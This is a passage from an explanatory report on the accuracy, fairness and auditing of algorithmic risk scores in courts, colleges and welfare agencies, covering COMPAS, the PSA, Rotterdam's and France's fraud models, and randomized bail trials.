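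The flag for violence did much worse, with an AUC of 0.584. About 13% of flagged defendants had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with 5% of the others. The flag missed more than 70% of the defendants who were later arrested or charged for violence.

Severson and colleagues could not test whether the PSA works equally well across races, because race was missing for 64.6% of the sample. They tested only for differences by sex and found similar AUCs for men and women. Similar AUCs are weak evidence of fairness, because AUC does not measure whether a tool overstates one group's risk.

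The researchers say they limited the sample to people whom courts had released, but their table lists only 83.4% of the defendants as released, and they don't explain the difference. If they counted the rest as having appeared in court and stayed out of trouble, the reported success rates are too high, probably most of all at the highest scores. The tool would then rank people by risk more accurately than the study suggests.

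Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups. The evidence that Severson and colleagues review is mixed. An earlier study of Bernalillo County, which records race, found no statistically significant racial differences in how well the scores predict. A study in Kentucky found some differences that needed further investigation.

### Predicting success at college

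Colleges use similar models to choose whom to admit and whom to offer extra support. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) trained several common types of model to predict who would complete a bachelor's degree, using a federal survey that followed about 15,000 young people for ten years, starting in high school.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
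| Graduates whom the models expected to fail | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Non-graduates whom the models expected to succeed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

If a college used such a model for admissions, it would reject more of the Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If it used the same model to offer tutoring, the second row would matter more, and the college would overlook most of the white and Asian students who were going to drop out. The researchers also tried several standard methods of reducing bias, with little success overall. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because graduation rates differ between the groups.

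Bird, Castleman and Song (2025), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, avoided this difficulty by testing calibration. They used records from Virginia's community colleges to build one model that predicts course completion and another that predicts degree completion. Black students did worse than white students with the same predicted chance of success. A college that gave extra help to the students with the lowest scores would therefore pass over some Black students who were at greater risk than white students it helped.

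This finding is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Gándara and colleagues, whose models underestimated Black students who graduated. They compared students with the same outcome, while this study compared students with the same score, and a single model can make both errors.

The size of the bias in Virginia depended on how many students a college planned to help. In the degree model, the bias was more than five times as large when "at risk" meant the bottom tenth of scores as when it meant the bottom half. In the course model, the bias was larger with the bottom half. Bird and colleagues attribute part of the bias to the colleges' records, which predicted success less well for Black students, particularly new ones. Collecting better data might therefore help more than adjusting the model.

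### Simple rules and complex tools

More data does not always make predictions more accurate. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, studied COMPAS, the commercial score that set off the dispute over error rates. Its developer collects up to 137 pieces of information on a defendant. In records of 7,214 people from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS correctly predicted for 65% of them whether they would be arrested again within two years. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right for 67%.

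They also paid people online to read short descriptions of 1,000 of these defendants and guess who would reoffend. The pooled guesses of 20 people were right 67% of the time, again about the same as COMPAS. The descriptions left out race, but the error rates still differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, participants wrongly predicted that 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants would, compared with 40% and 25% for COMPAS.

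The company replied that its risk score uses only six of the inputs and that the results confirmed its accuracy. Other critics objected that an average participant working alone was right only 62% of the time, and that courts do not have 20 people vote on each defendant.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether they were right. Judges rarely learn this so quickly, so Lin, Jung and colleagues also tested people without the feedback, and they did much worse than the algorithms. For violent crime, participants were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. This comparison overstates how well COMPAS predicts, because only about 11% of defendants were arrested for violence, so predicting that nobody would be is also right 89% of the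 time. People also did worse than algorithms when they had more information about each case.

These replies challenge the claim that untrained people predict as well as a tool, but not the finding that a short formula does. Angelino and colleagues (2017) had already matched COMPAS on the Florida data with three rules, which predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Outside criminal justice, Salganik and colleagues (2020) asked 160 research teams to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction from thousands of facts about children and their families. The best entries predicted only slightly better than a formula with four inputs.

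An agency usually gives up little accuracy by choosing a points table that people can check for themselves, which weakens the case for secret or complicated tools. But a simple table is not necessarily fairer, since much of PATTERN's racial gap comes from age and criminal history, which simple tables also use.

### People with no outcome to check

Validation studies need outcome data, which is missing for some people. If a court detains a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether he would have returned to court on his own. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Severson and Ferguson had to drop 9,901 cases from their Bernalillo County study, leaving 22,387, because the defendant had spent no time in the community before the case closed.

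Judges often detain people for reasons that are not in the data, so the released defendants in a validation study can differ from the detained ones left out. Suppose a tool gives the same score to 100 defendants from the north of a city and 100 from the south, and 40 in each group would miss court if released. One judge questions the northerners carefully and detains the 50 who seem least reliable, including 30 who would have missed court. Of the 50 released, 10 miss court, or 20%. Another judge detains 50 southerners roughly at random, and 20 of the 50 released miss court, or 40%. In a validation study, the tool would appear to underpredict southerners' risk relative to northerners', although the same score means the same risk in both groups.

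*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial solution to the problem of missing outcome data. The study examined about 750,000 bail decisions in New York City and trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court. If the algorithm would detain someone whom a judge released, the result of its decision is known, because a detained person cannot miss court. If it would release someone whom a judge detained, the data don't show whether that person would have missed court.

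They therefore tested the algorithm only on extra detentions:

1. Courts assign cases to judges in a way that is close to random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.
2. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released, all of whom had known outcomes.
3. They let the algorithm detain more of these people, starting with the riskiest, until it had detained as large a share as a stricter group of judges.
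4. They compared the number of missed court dates with the number among the stricter judges' defendants.

For example, if lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, the algorithm has to pick 10 of the 90 to detain. Its choices prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' choices did, with the same number of extra detentions.

The headline results go further and rely on more assumptions. In a simulation of the whole city, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detentions by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities in detention. These estimates assume that detained defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar files, and the researchers tested how far the results depended on this. Some of the judges' mistakes could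 be detected without this assumption. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those they released missed court.

### Accurate scores and better decisions

Even this simulation only estimates what would happen if courts followed the algorithm every time. Judges receive the score as advice and can ignore it. They may also use it more for some defendants than for others, which could make decisions less fair even if the scores are equally accurate for everyone. A validation study would not detect any of this, because the PSA's AUC in New Mexico would be about the same even if every judge ignored the score.

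Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research separates validation studies, which test how well the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicts, from implementation studies, which look at how its use affects decisions and outcomes. Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico keep using the PSA based on a validation study. They point out that judges without a tool also make errors and may be biased. That is a reasonable argument for trying the tool, but finding out whether fewer people miss court or are jailed unnecessarily requires comparing cases decided with the score to similar cases decided without it.

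A college, too, can identify exactly which students will drop out and still not help them, if its tutoring doesn't work or helps the flagged students least. To learn whether risk scores improve outcomes, researchers have to study what happens when people use them, as they have with the PSA in court and with Wisconsin's dropout score in schools.

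## Outside audits of scoring systems in use

Owners of scoring tools usually pay for validation studies or supply the records for them. Journalists, campaigners and independent researchers also test these tools, sometimes against the owner's wishes, and their findings depend on the information they can obtain.

### How outsiders get in

An auditor can use people's scores and later records to calculate error rates for each group. With only the model, the auditor can find out which facts raise a score, but not whether people to whom those facts apply broke the rules more often.

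| System | What outsiders obtained | How they got it | What they could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Florida | Scores and later arrests | Public records | Error rates by race |
| Rotterdam, welfare | The model, its code and its input data | Freedom-of-information requests, negotiation and an official's mistake | Which traits raise a score |
| France, family benefits | Code and weights | Freedom-of-information requests | Scores of invented claimants |
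| Sweden, parental benefit | Results of past investigations | A government inspectorate | Flags and errors by group |
| UK, benefit advances | The department's own analysis, partly blacked out | Freedom-of-information request | Nothing directly |
| Netherlands, student grants | Lawyers' accounts of their cases | A survey | Who ended up accused |
| Barcelona, job placement | Five years of decisions | The agency's cooperation | Selection rates at several stages |

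Outside auditors can wait years for access to a scoring system. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked governments across Europe for fraud models and the data behind them. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that only one of the dozens of cities contacted, Rotterdam, handed over its model, and it took nearly two years. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead, but the file that produced the charts contained the real records. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose much less.

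### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, a tool that Broward County, Florida, used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The audit made risk scores a public controversy. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the calculations secret. But Florida has strong open-records laws, and the sheriff's office released the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014.

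In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica limited its analysis to the 11,757 people scored before trial. Its reporters looked up these people's later arrests in public court and jail records, matching them by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found mistakes in just under 4% of the matches. They then counted medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending and compared them with new arrests over two years.

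The table gives their results for 7,214 people, next to figures that correct an error in the sample.

| | Black, 2016 | White, 2016 | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| New arrest despite a low score | 35% | 29% | 27% | 22% |

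Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. The company argued that the scores predicted equally well for both races, since a flag was right about as often for Black defendants as for white ones. It attributed the gap in false positives to different base rates, which it said ProPublica had ignored. It also objected to counting medium scores as flags.

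ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the company's user guide groups medium and high scores together as the ones that interest supervision agencies. When the reporters counted only high scores, the racial gap grew to three to one. They had also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and broad age band with similar criminal records, charges and later behaviour.

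### What the exchange settled

Both sides' main figures were correct, which the impossibility theorems allow when base rates differ. Even if COMPAS had the same predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be about 41% in the corrected data. Base rates therefore account for roughly four fifths of the gap in false positive rates in COMPAS, compared with about a quarter in PATTERN, the federal prison tool. If arrests are a fair record of crime, Northpointe's defence of COMPAS was much stronger than the same defence of PATTERN would be.

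The exchange did not settle which measure a court should care about, and neither side noticed an error in the data, although Northpointe and a group of academic critics had both reanalysed it. ProPublica had left out people without a new arrest if it had followed them for less than two years, but kept people with a new arrest however recently they had been scored. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this added 998 people with new arrests and raised the share of people with a new arrest from 36% to 45%. The false positive rate did not change, because it only counts people without a new arrest, but flagged people were arrested again less often than either side had believed. In the corrected data, COMPAS was right for 66% of defendants, while predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been right for 64%. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica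 had published its files.

Researchers still disagree about whether COMPAS scores Black defendants more harshly than their records justify. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that the average Black person in the data gets a score 12% to 19% higher than other people with the same criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. But COMPAS does not use race as an input, so any such effect has to come from other inputs, such as education and employment. If a study measures these poorly, their effect will look like an effect of race. Age causes a similar problem. ProPublica sorted defendants into only three age bands, and attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest that much of the apparent race effect could come from the way COMPAS weighs age.

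The last row of the table complicates the accusation, because Black defendants with low scores were arrested again more often than white defendants with low scores. By the test of equal meaning, COMPAS was, if anything, too lenient with them. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) found no detectable racial difference in new arrests within risk groups in the first months, but a difference appeared in the low-risk group after about nine months. Whether a study finds the scores fair could therefore depend on whether it follows people for six months or two years. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support may drive the later gap. Heavier policing could produce the same pattern, since the data record arrests rather than crimes.

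### Inside Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model combined 315 inputs in 500 small decision trees and gave each person a score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, languages, relationship history and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated, on average, the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, while investigators visited others at home and counted their toothbrushes. A small mistake could lead to a large repayment demand or the loss of all benefits.

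Braun and colleagues first compared the model's scores for real groups, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. This second test separates the effect of sex from the effects of traits that tend to go with it.

| Comparison | How much more likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.25 times |
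| People with poor Dutch, compared with proficient speakers | 2.2 times |
| Financially struggling mothers, compared with men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers, compared with single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

In the first two rows, only sex or language ability changes for the same set of people. In the last two, several traits change at once, which can produce very rare combinations, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler. The auditors therefore repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

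Age had the most influence on the score, and young people scored highest, even though the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Random checks found a rule breach in about 21% of cases, so the model would have found one in roughly 32%. About two thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong. The label included any failure to report a change in income or living situation, not only fraud.

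The auditors could not show that the model treated any group unfairly relative to that group's actual rate of breaches, because Rotterdam did not release the investigation results for individuals. Those results might have been misleading anyway, since the training data came partly from anonymous tips and from sweeps of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

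The city accepted the findings. It said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions, that it had changed the inputs four times, and that the model could never be entirely free of bias. It suspended the model in 2021 and ruled out using language as an input. The model's code had contained a test for the overrepresentation of certain groups, but staff had never run it.

Smaller places often used cruder systems. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities relied for two decades on a spreadsheet scorecard, which reporters obtained and reconstructed for Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*.

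### France's family benefits score

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, has used a score on a much larger scale since 2010. About 32 million people live in households that receive its benefits, and it recalculates scores every month. The score selects seven in ten of the people who get an in-depth home investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*.

Two groups tested the score using its code. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights organisation, used the variables and their weights to calculate scores for invented claimants who differed only in employment, income, benefits, marital status and disability. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes its own analysis with the newspaper *Le Monde*. Both groups found that poorer people got higher suspicion scores. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) lists factors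 that raise the score, including having a low income, being unemployed, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, spending much of one's income on rent and working with a disability.

CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, told the French Senate that the agency did not target single parents. According to the newspaper The Connexion, he said families in fragile situations got more inspections because there were more of them among claimants. That would explain why many inspected people are single parents, but not why being a single parent raises the score of an otherwise identical claimant.

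The agency has a better argument for targeting overpayments. Claimants or local offices eventually correct about 90% of underpayments without an inspection, but only 40% of overpayments, according to the minutes of its ethics committee (CNAF, 2025). An inspector who finds an underpayment also has to correct it. According to the same minutes, the data support the claim that the model does not discriminate directly. The agency's opponents cite an internal study from 2025 in which, they say, the agency admits discriminatory effects. Both positions can be true, because a model that doesn't sort people by a protected trait can still burden one group far more than others.

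La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) announced that ten more organisations had joined its lawsuit, bringing the total to 25. The case is before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and in January the plaintiffs expected a hearing in the spring. CNAF introduced a new model that month and published it on 15 January, but according to La Quadrature du Net, it was still defending the secrecy of the current code in court five days later. Publishing the 2026 model will help people it now scores, but the plaintiffs are challenging a decision made under the previous model, which La Quadrature du Net (2026) had to request separately.

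### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to pick out suspicious claims for the benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency refused to give details to Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, arguing that disclosure would help people cheat. The reporters instead got data from the inspectorate that oversees the agency. It covered about 6,000 investigations from 2017, some chosen by the model and others at random. The random cases showed how often each group made mistakes when it had not been singled out.

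The reporters found in 2024 that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The inspectorate had warned in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the inspectorate's analysis as flawed. The agency maintained that the system was legal. It stopped using the model in 2025, after Sweden's data protection authority had started an inspection.

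The UK Department for Work and Pensions itself tested the machine-learning model it uses to review requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's fairness analysis, and *The Guardian* reported on it in December 2024. The model wrongly selected people from some age, disability, marital status and nationality groups more often than others. The department had blacked out which groups were worse off and by how much, and it had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion.

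The department kept the model in use, saying that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a caseworker always makes the final decision. That safeguard depends on how caseworkers respond to a flag, which the analysis did not examine. Even if the caseworker approves an advance, the claimant has been harmed if the check made them wait longer for it.

### Dutch student grants

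Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. DUO, which pays the grant, used a points profile from 2012 to decide whose address to check. Young students, students in vocational education and students registered close to their parents' home scored higher. Inspectors visited the address and questioned neighbours. Students who failed the check had to repay the money and often pay a fine.

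The profile did not include nationality or ethnicity. In June 2023, reporters from the broadcaster NOS, the investigative platform Investico and the higher-education press agency HOP asked lawyers about the students they had defended. Of 376 students, 97% had a migration background. This figure is weak evidence of how the profile worked, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from other accused students and inspectors also made choices during visits. Still, it led the education minister to halt use of the profile within days.

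The ministry then commissioned the consultancy PwC, which concluded in 2024 that the profile had discriminated indirectly. Students with a migration background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, so these criteria, though neutral in themselves, made them more likely to be checked. The minister apologised, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 people. The childcare benefits scandal had given Dutch officials strong reasons to act quickly. Students are now selected for checks at random, so their type of school no longer makes a home visit more likely.

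### Where disparities arise in a public employment agency

All these audits start from the score, but people and software make most decisions together. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed candidates through every stage at Barcelona Activa, the city's job placement service. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate–vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022. The service uses TalentClue, a commercial search platform that ranks candidates for a vacancy but does not predict their behaviour.

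A placement has seven stages. An employer sends a vacancy, the agency assigns an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. The platform searches its database and returns a list of profiles. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews and chooses.

Over the whole process, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The gaps appeared in between:

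- **Matching.** The vacancies matched to women had minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men. Women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors.
- **Shortlisting by pay.** For jobs that paid between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. For jobs below €15,000 there was no gap.
- **Shortlisting by hours.** The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time jobs.
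- **Shortlisting by sector.** In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of matched candidates but 15% of those shortlisted.

The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

The audit could not determine whether the platform or the analysts caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they used these filters. The company did not disclose how it ranks people, and the agency kept no record of search terms or of the profiles that searches left out. The data also lacked qualifications and experience, so some gaps could reflect differences between candidates. Galdón-Clavell argues that preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs because analysts do the matching. But the audit also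 attributes falling shortlisting rates to a probable rise in applications, which suggests candidates had some influence over which jobs they were considered for.

The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Part of the drop occurred because the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18% to 9%. But the gap also shrank relative to that rate, from about a third of it to a seventh, so women's relative position improved. An audit of either year alone would have been misleading about the other.

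### Language models as scorers

Each system in these audits was built for one task. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind a chatbot, can also produce a risk score from a written description of a person. The best-known tests of this ability are laboratory experiments, not audits of courts, schools or benefit offices that use such models.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores*, gave models descriptions of people from US census data and asked for the chance of outcomes such as a high income. The models ranked people fairly well, but their probabilities were badly calibrated, and models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, asked models to judge hypothetical defendants from a short text in the defendant's words.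 The models convicted 69% of defendants who used African American English and 62% of those who used standard American English.

Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best ones, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the second experiment points to a problem that audits of points tables do not have. A clerk's points table doesn't include how a defendant talks, but dialect can affect the output of a language model given an interview transcript, even if nobody lists it as an input. An auditor would need the prompt, the model version and the documents the model read, and an agency can change any of these quickly.

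### Whether agencies should profile people at all

After ten years of such findings, Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that governments should ban risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security rather than keep trying to fix these systems. Risk profiling here means any estimate of how likely a person is to break a law or rule. The report's survey of harmful cases covers nine countries, including all four whose benefit systems appear above.

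The argument begins with label bias, because agencies can learn only from past investigations, which focused on poor and marginalised people. More data cannot remove the bias because it comes from how society and institutions treat people, and a technical correction only makes the result look neutral. Even with perfect data, an agency that looks only for fraud by benefit claimants has already decided whom to scrutinise. A profile also singles people out for resembling past offenders, not for anything they have done. Amnesty International notes that governments have published very little evidence that profiling works, and cites scholars who call it pseudoscience.

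Agencies answer that they cannot check everyone and must choose where to start. A rough calculation from Rotterdam's figures suggests that, to find 300 breaches, the city would have to investigate about 1,430 people chosen at random but only about 950 chosen by its model, so profiling would spare nearly 500 households an investigation. Rotterdam also argued that finding a mistake early keeps the claimant's debt small. CNAF reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. But the 2025 total comes from 29.2 million checks of every kind, so it does not show how much the score contributed.

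Everybody benefits from fewer investigations, but the remaining ones fall on the same few groups year after year. A model that is only 50% better than chance is a weak justification for that, particularly when its output leads to home visits. Agencies also have an option between profiling and random selection. CNAF (2026) explains that its local offices also select files because of inconsistencies, such as information from another body that contradicts a claim. An inconsistency concerns the person's own file and gives them something specific to answer. According to the notes of the agency's ethics working group (CNAF (2025)), a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid.

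Amnesty International's case is harder to apply to courts. A benefit office can choose files at random, but judges would not release defendants that way. Without a score, a judge still has to estimate whether a defendant will return to court, using some of the same facts about their past. A ban on scores would remove one source of bias but leave the judge's predictions, which are harder to audit because nobody writes them down.

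### What would have happened without the tool

None of these audits can show whether a tool made decisions fairer or less fair. ProPublica measured how often COMPAS was wrong about Black defendants in Broward County, but not how often judges there would have been wrong without it. If judges without COMPAS would have jailed even more Black defendants who posed no risk, the score could have reduced the disparity despite its uneven errors. If judges mostly ignored the score, its errors may have had very little effect on decisions.

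Rotterdam's alternatives to its scoring model included random samples and sweeps that singled out one group in one neighbourhood. The model, which flagged migrant mothers too often, was worse than random samples but may have been better than the sweeps. After the city dropped the model, the effect on claimants depended on which method replaced it.

Comparing a group's rates before and after an agency adopts a tool is not enough to show the tool's effect, because other things change at the same time, as they did in Barcelona without any documented change to the system. Some courts have allowed a better comparison by showing judges the score in some cases and not in others over the same period.

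## Trials and natural experiments in courts

The first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score with real judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a commissioner, who acts as the judge at this stage, holds a short hearing and chooses between a signature bond, which frees the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. Defendants who cannot pay the deposit stay in jail.

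From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks scored the county's cases with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial tool that New Mexico's courts also use. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the cases were randomized. The clerks gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a bail recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. A court employee assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not influence them.

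Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) followed the cases for two years. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, they report that commissioners moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. The change was clear for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest.

| Decision, defendants with a score of 5 | Commissioner saw the score | Commissioner did not |
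|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Of the defendants whose commissioner saw the score, 28% were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial also found no statistically significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

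Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo that clerks in the county would print scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, seven months before Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) delivered even an interim report.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail decisions hardly affect behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would have acted differently under a different bail decision, so even a perfect score could have prevented little crime. The second explanation does not explain why the number of days in jail stayed the same, since a good score could have reduced it by sparing harmless people cash bail.

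The trial may also understate the score's effect because the same officials handled cases with and without it. After reading hundreds of printouts, an official may learn how the tool rates people and apply this to cases without a printout. The researchers looked for signs that one case influenced the next and found no problem.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Counting arrests does not show whether individual decisions got better. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They considered two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, which shows up in the records. The other is demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which nobody can observe because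 of the selective labels problem that also affects validation studies.

Randomisation can show how many needless demands for cash a risk score prevents, though not how many remain. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 defendants, and the judge sees the score in only one half. Because chance divided the defendants, about the same unknown number, N, in each half would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Without the score, 55 people get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, so the judge demanded cash unnecessarily from the other N − 55. With the score, 58 do, which leaves N − 58. The score has therefore prevented about three needless demands for cash, whatever N is. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so it would fail if judges told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved.

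The researchers also estimated how the tool would have done without a judge, which no court had tried. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the outcome is on record. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases. The range was narrow enough to be useful, partly because most disagreements were of the first kind.

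### The judge, the score and both together

Judges in the trial departed from the tool's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the number of mistakes of either kind, overall or among white defendants, non-white defendants, men or women.

The tool alone would have done worse than the judge because it would have unnecessarily required cash from more people. This result was statistically significant for the whole sample, for non-white defendants and for men. For non-white defendants, the tool would also have made significantly more total mistakes than the judge working alone. The results for white defendants and for women were less clear.

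Whether the judge or the tool is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues preferred the judge if a needless demand for cash was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the researchers did not prefer the tool at any ratio. They also had Llama 3, an open language model that is now outdated, decide from the same inputs, and it was harsher than the judge for every group.

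These comparisons test the county's bail recommendations, which depend on both scores and cut points. Dane County could have kept the same scores and recommended cash bail only for the riskiest defendants. This would have led to fewer needless demands for cash but more releases followed by an arrest. The researchers concluded that the best way to combine the judge and the tool is to show judges the recommendation only when the scores are high and the tool has flagged a risk of violence. Even that would have prevented only about one mistake per 100 cases.

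An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues of the same 1,891 cases gives the counts by race and sex. The table shows the share of each group that got a signature bond.

| Group | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 79% of 81 | 92% of 73 |
| White women | 79% of 115 | 79% of 131 |
| Non-white men | 71% of 366 | 70% of 368 |
| White men | 76% of 381 | 73% of 376 |
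| Everyone | 75% of 943 | 74% of 948 |

Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little effect on racial differences but may have widened the gap between men and women by making judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. They call this evidence suggestive, and the largest change in the table is based on about ten decisions. The PSA does not use sex as an input, so any such effect would come from differences in criminal records or from judges interpreting the same score differently for men and women.

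### Courts that adopted a score all at once

Most courts introduce a score for everyone on the same day, which rules out a trial but allows a natural experiment. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that did this. People arrested just before and just after the change should be similar, so a sudden shift in judges' decisions probably comes from the new policy. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and bonds that required no money rose by 6.5%, but both effects disappeared within two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, but there were some signs that non-violent crime did. These estimates cover all defendants together, so they do not show whether racial gaps changed.

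Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, and in June 2011 a law made the score a mandatory part of every bail decision. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examined the law's effects using more than a million criminal cases. According to the abstract reproduced by the American Judges Association (2017), judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only a little, and more of them missed court or committed crimes. The law did not affect racial disparities in detention, once Stevenson allowed for trends that already differed between regions.

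The changes also faded. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain was gone by early 2016.

Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing, after a conviction. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared the two states. Both reforms aimed to keep low-risk offenders out of jail or prison, and the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Incarceration rates barely changed in either state, and judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

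Judges can more easily defend overriding a risk score at sentencing than at a bail hearing. A bail judge is supposed to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or endanger the public, but a sentencing judge may also consider what the offender deserves. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, although the younger offender is more likely to reoffend. A judge who is lenient with the 19-year-old for that reason departs from the score without misjudging the risk.

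### What a recommendation adds to a score

Most tools give a judge both a risk estimate and advice on what to do about it. Kentucky introduced them at different times, which let Albright (2025) separate their effects in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Before June 2011, a court officer phoned the judge with details of the case, which could include a low, moderate or high risk level. A law that took effect that month kept the scoring method and added a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group.

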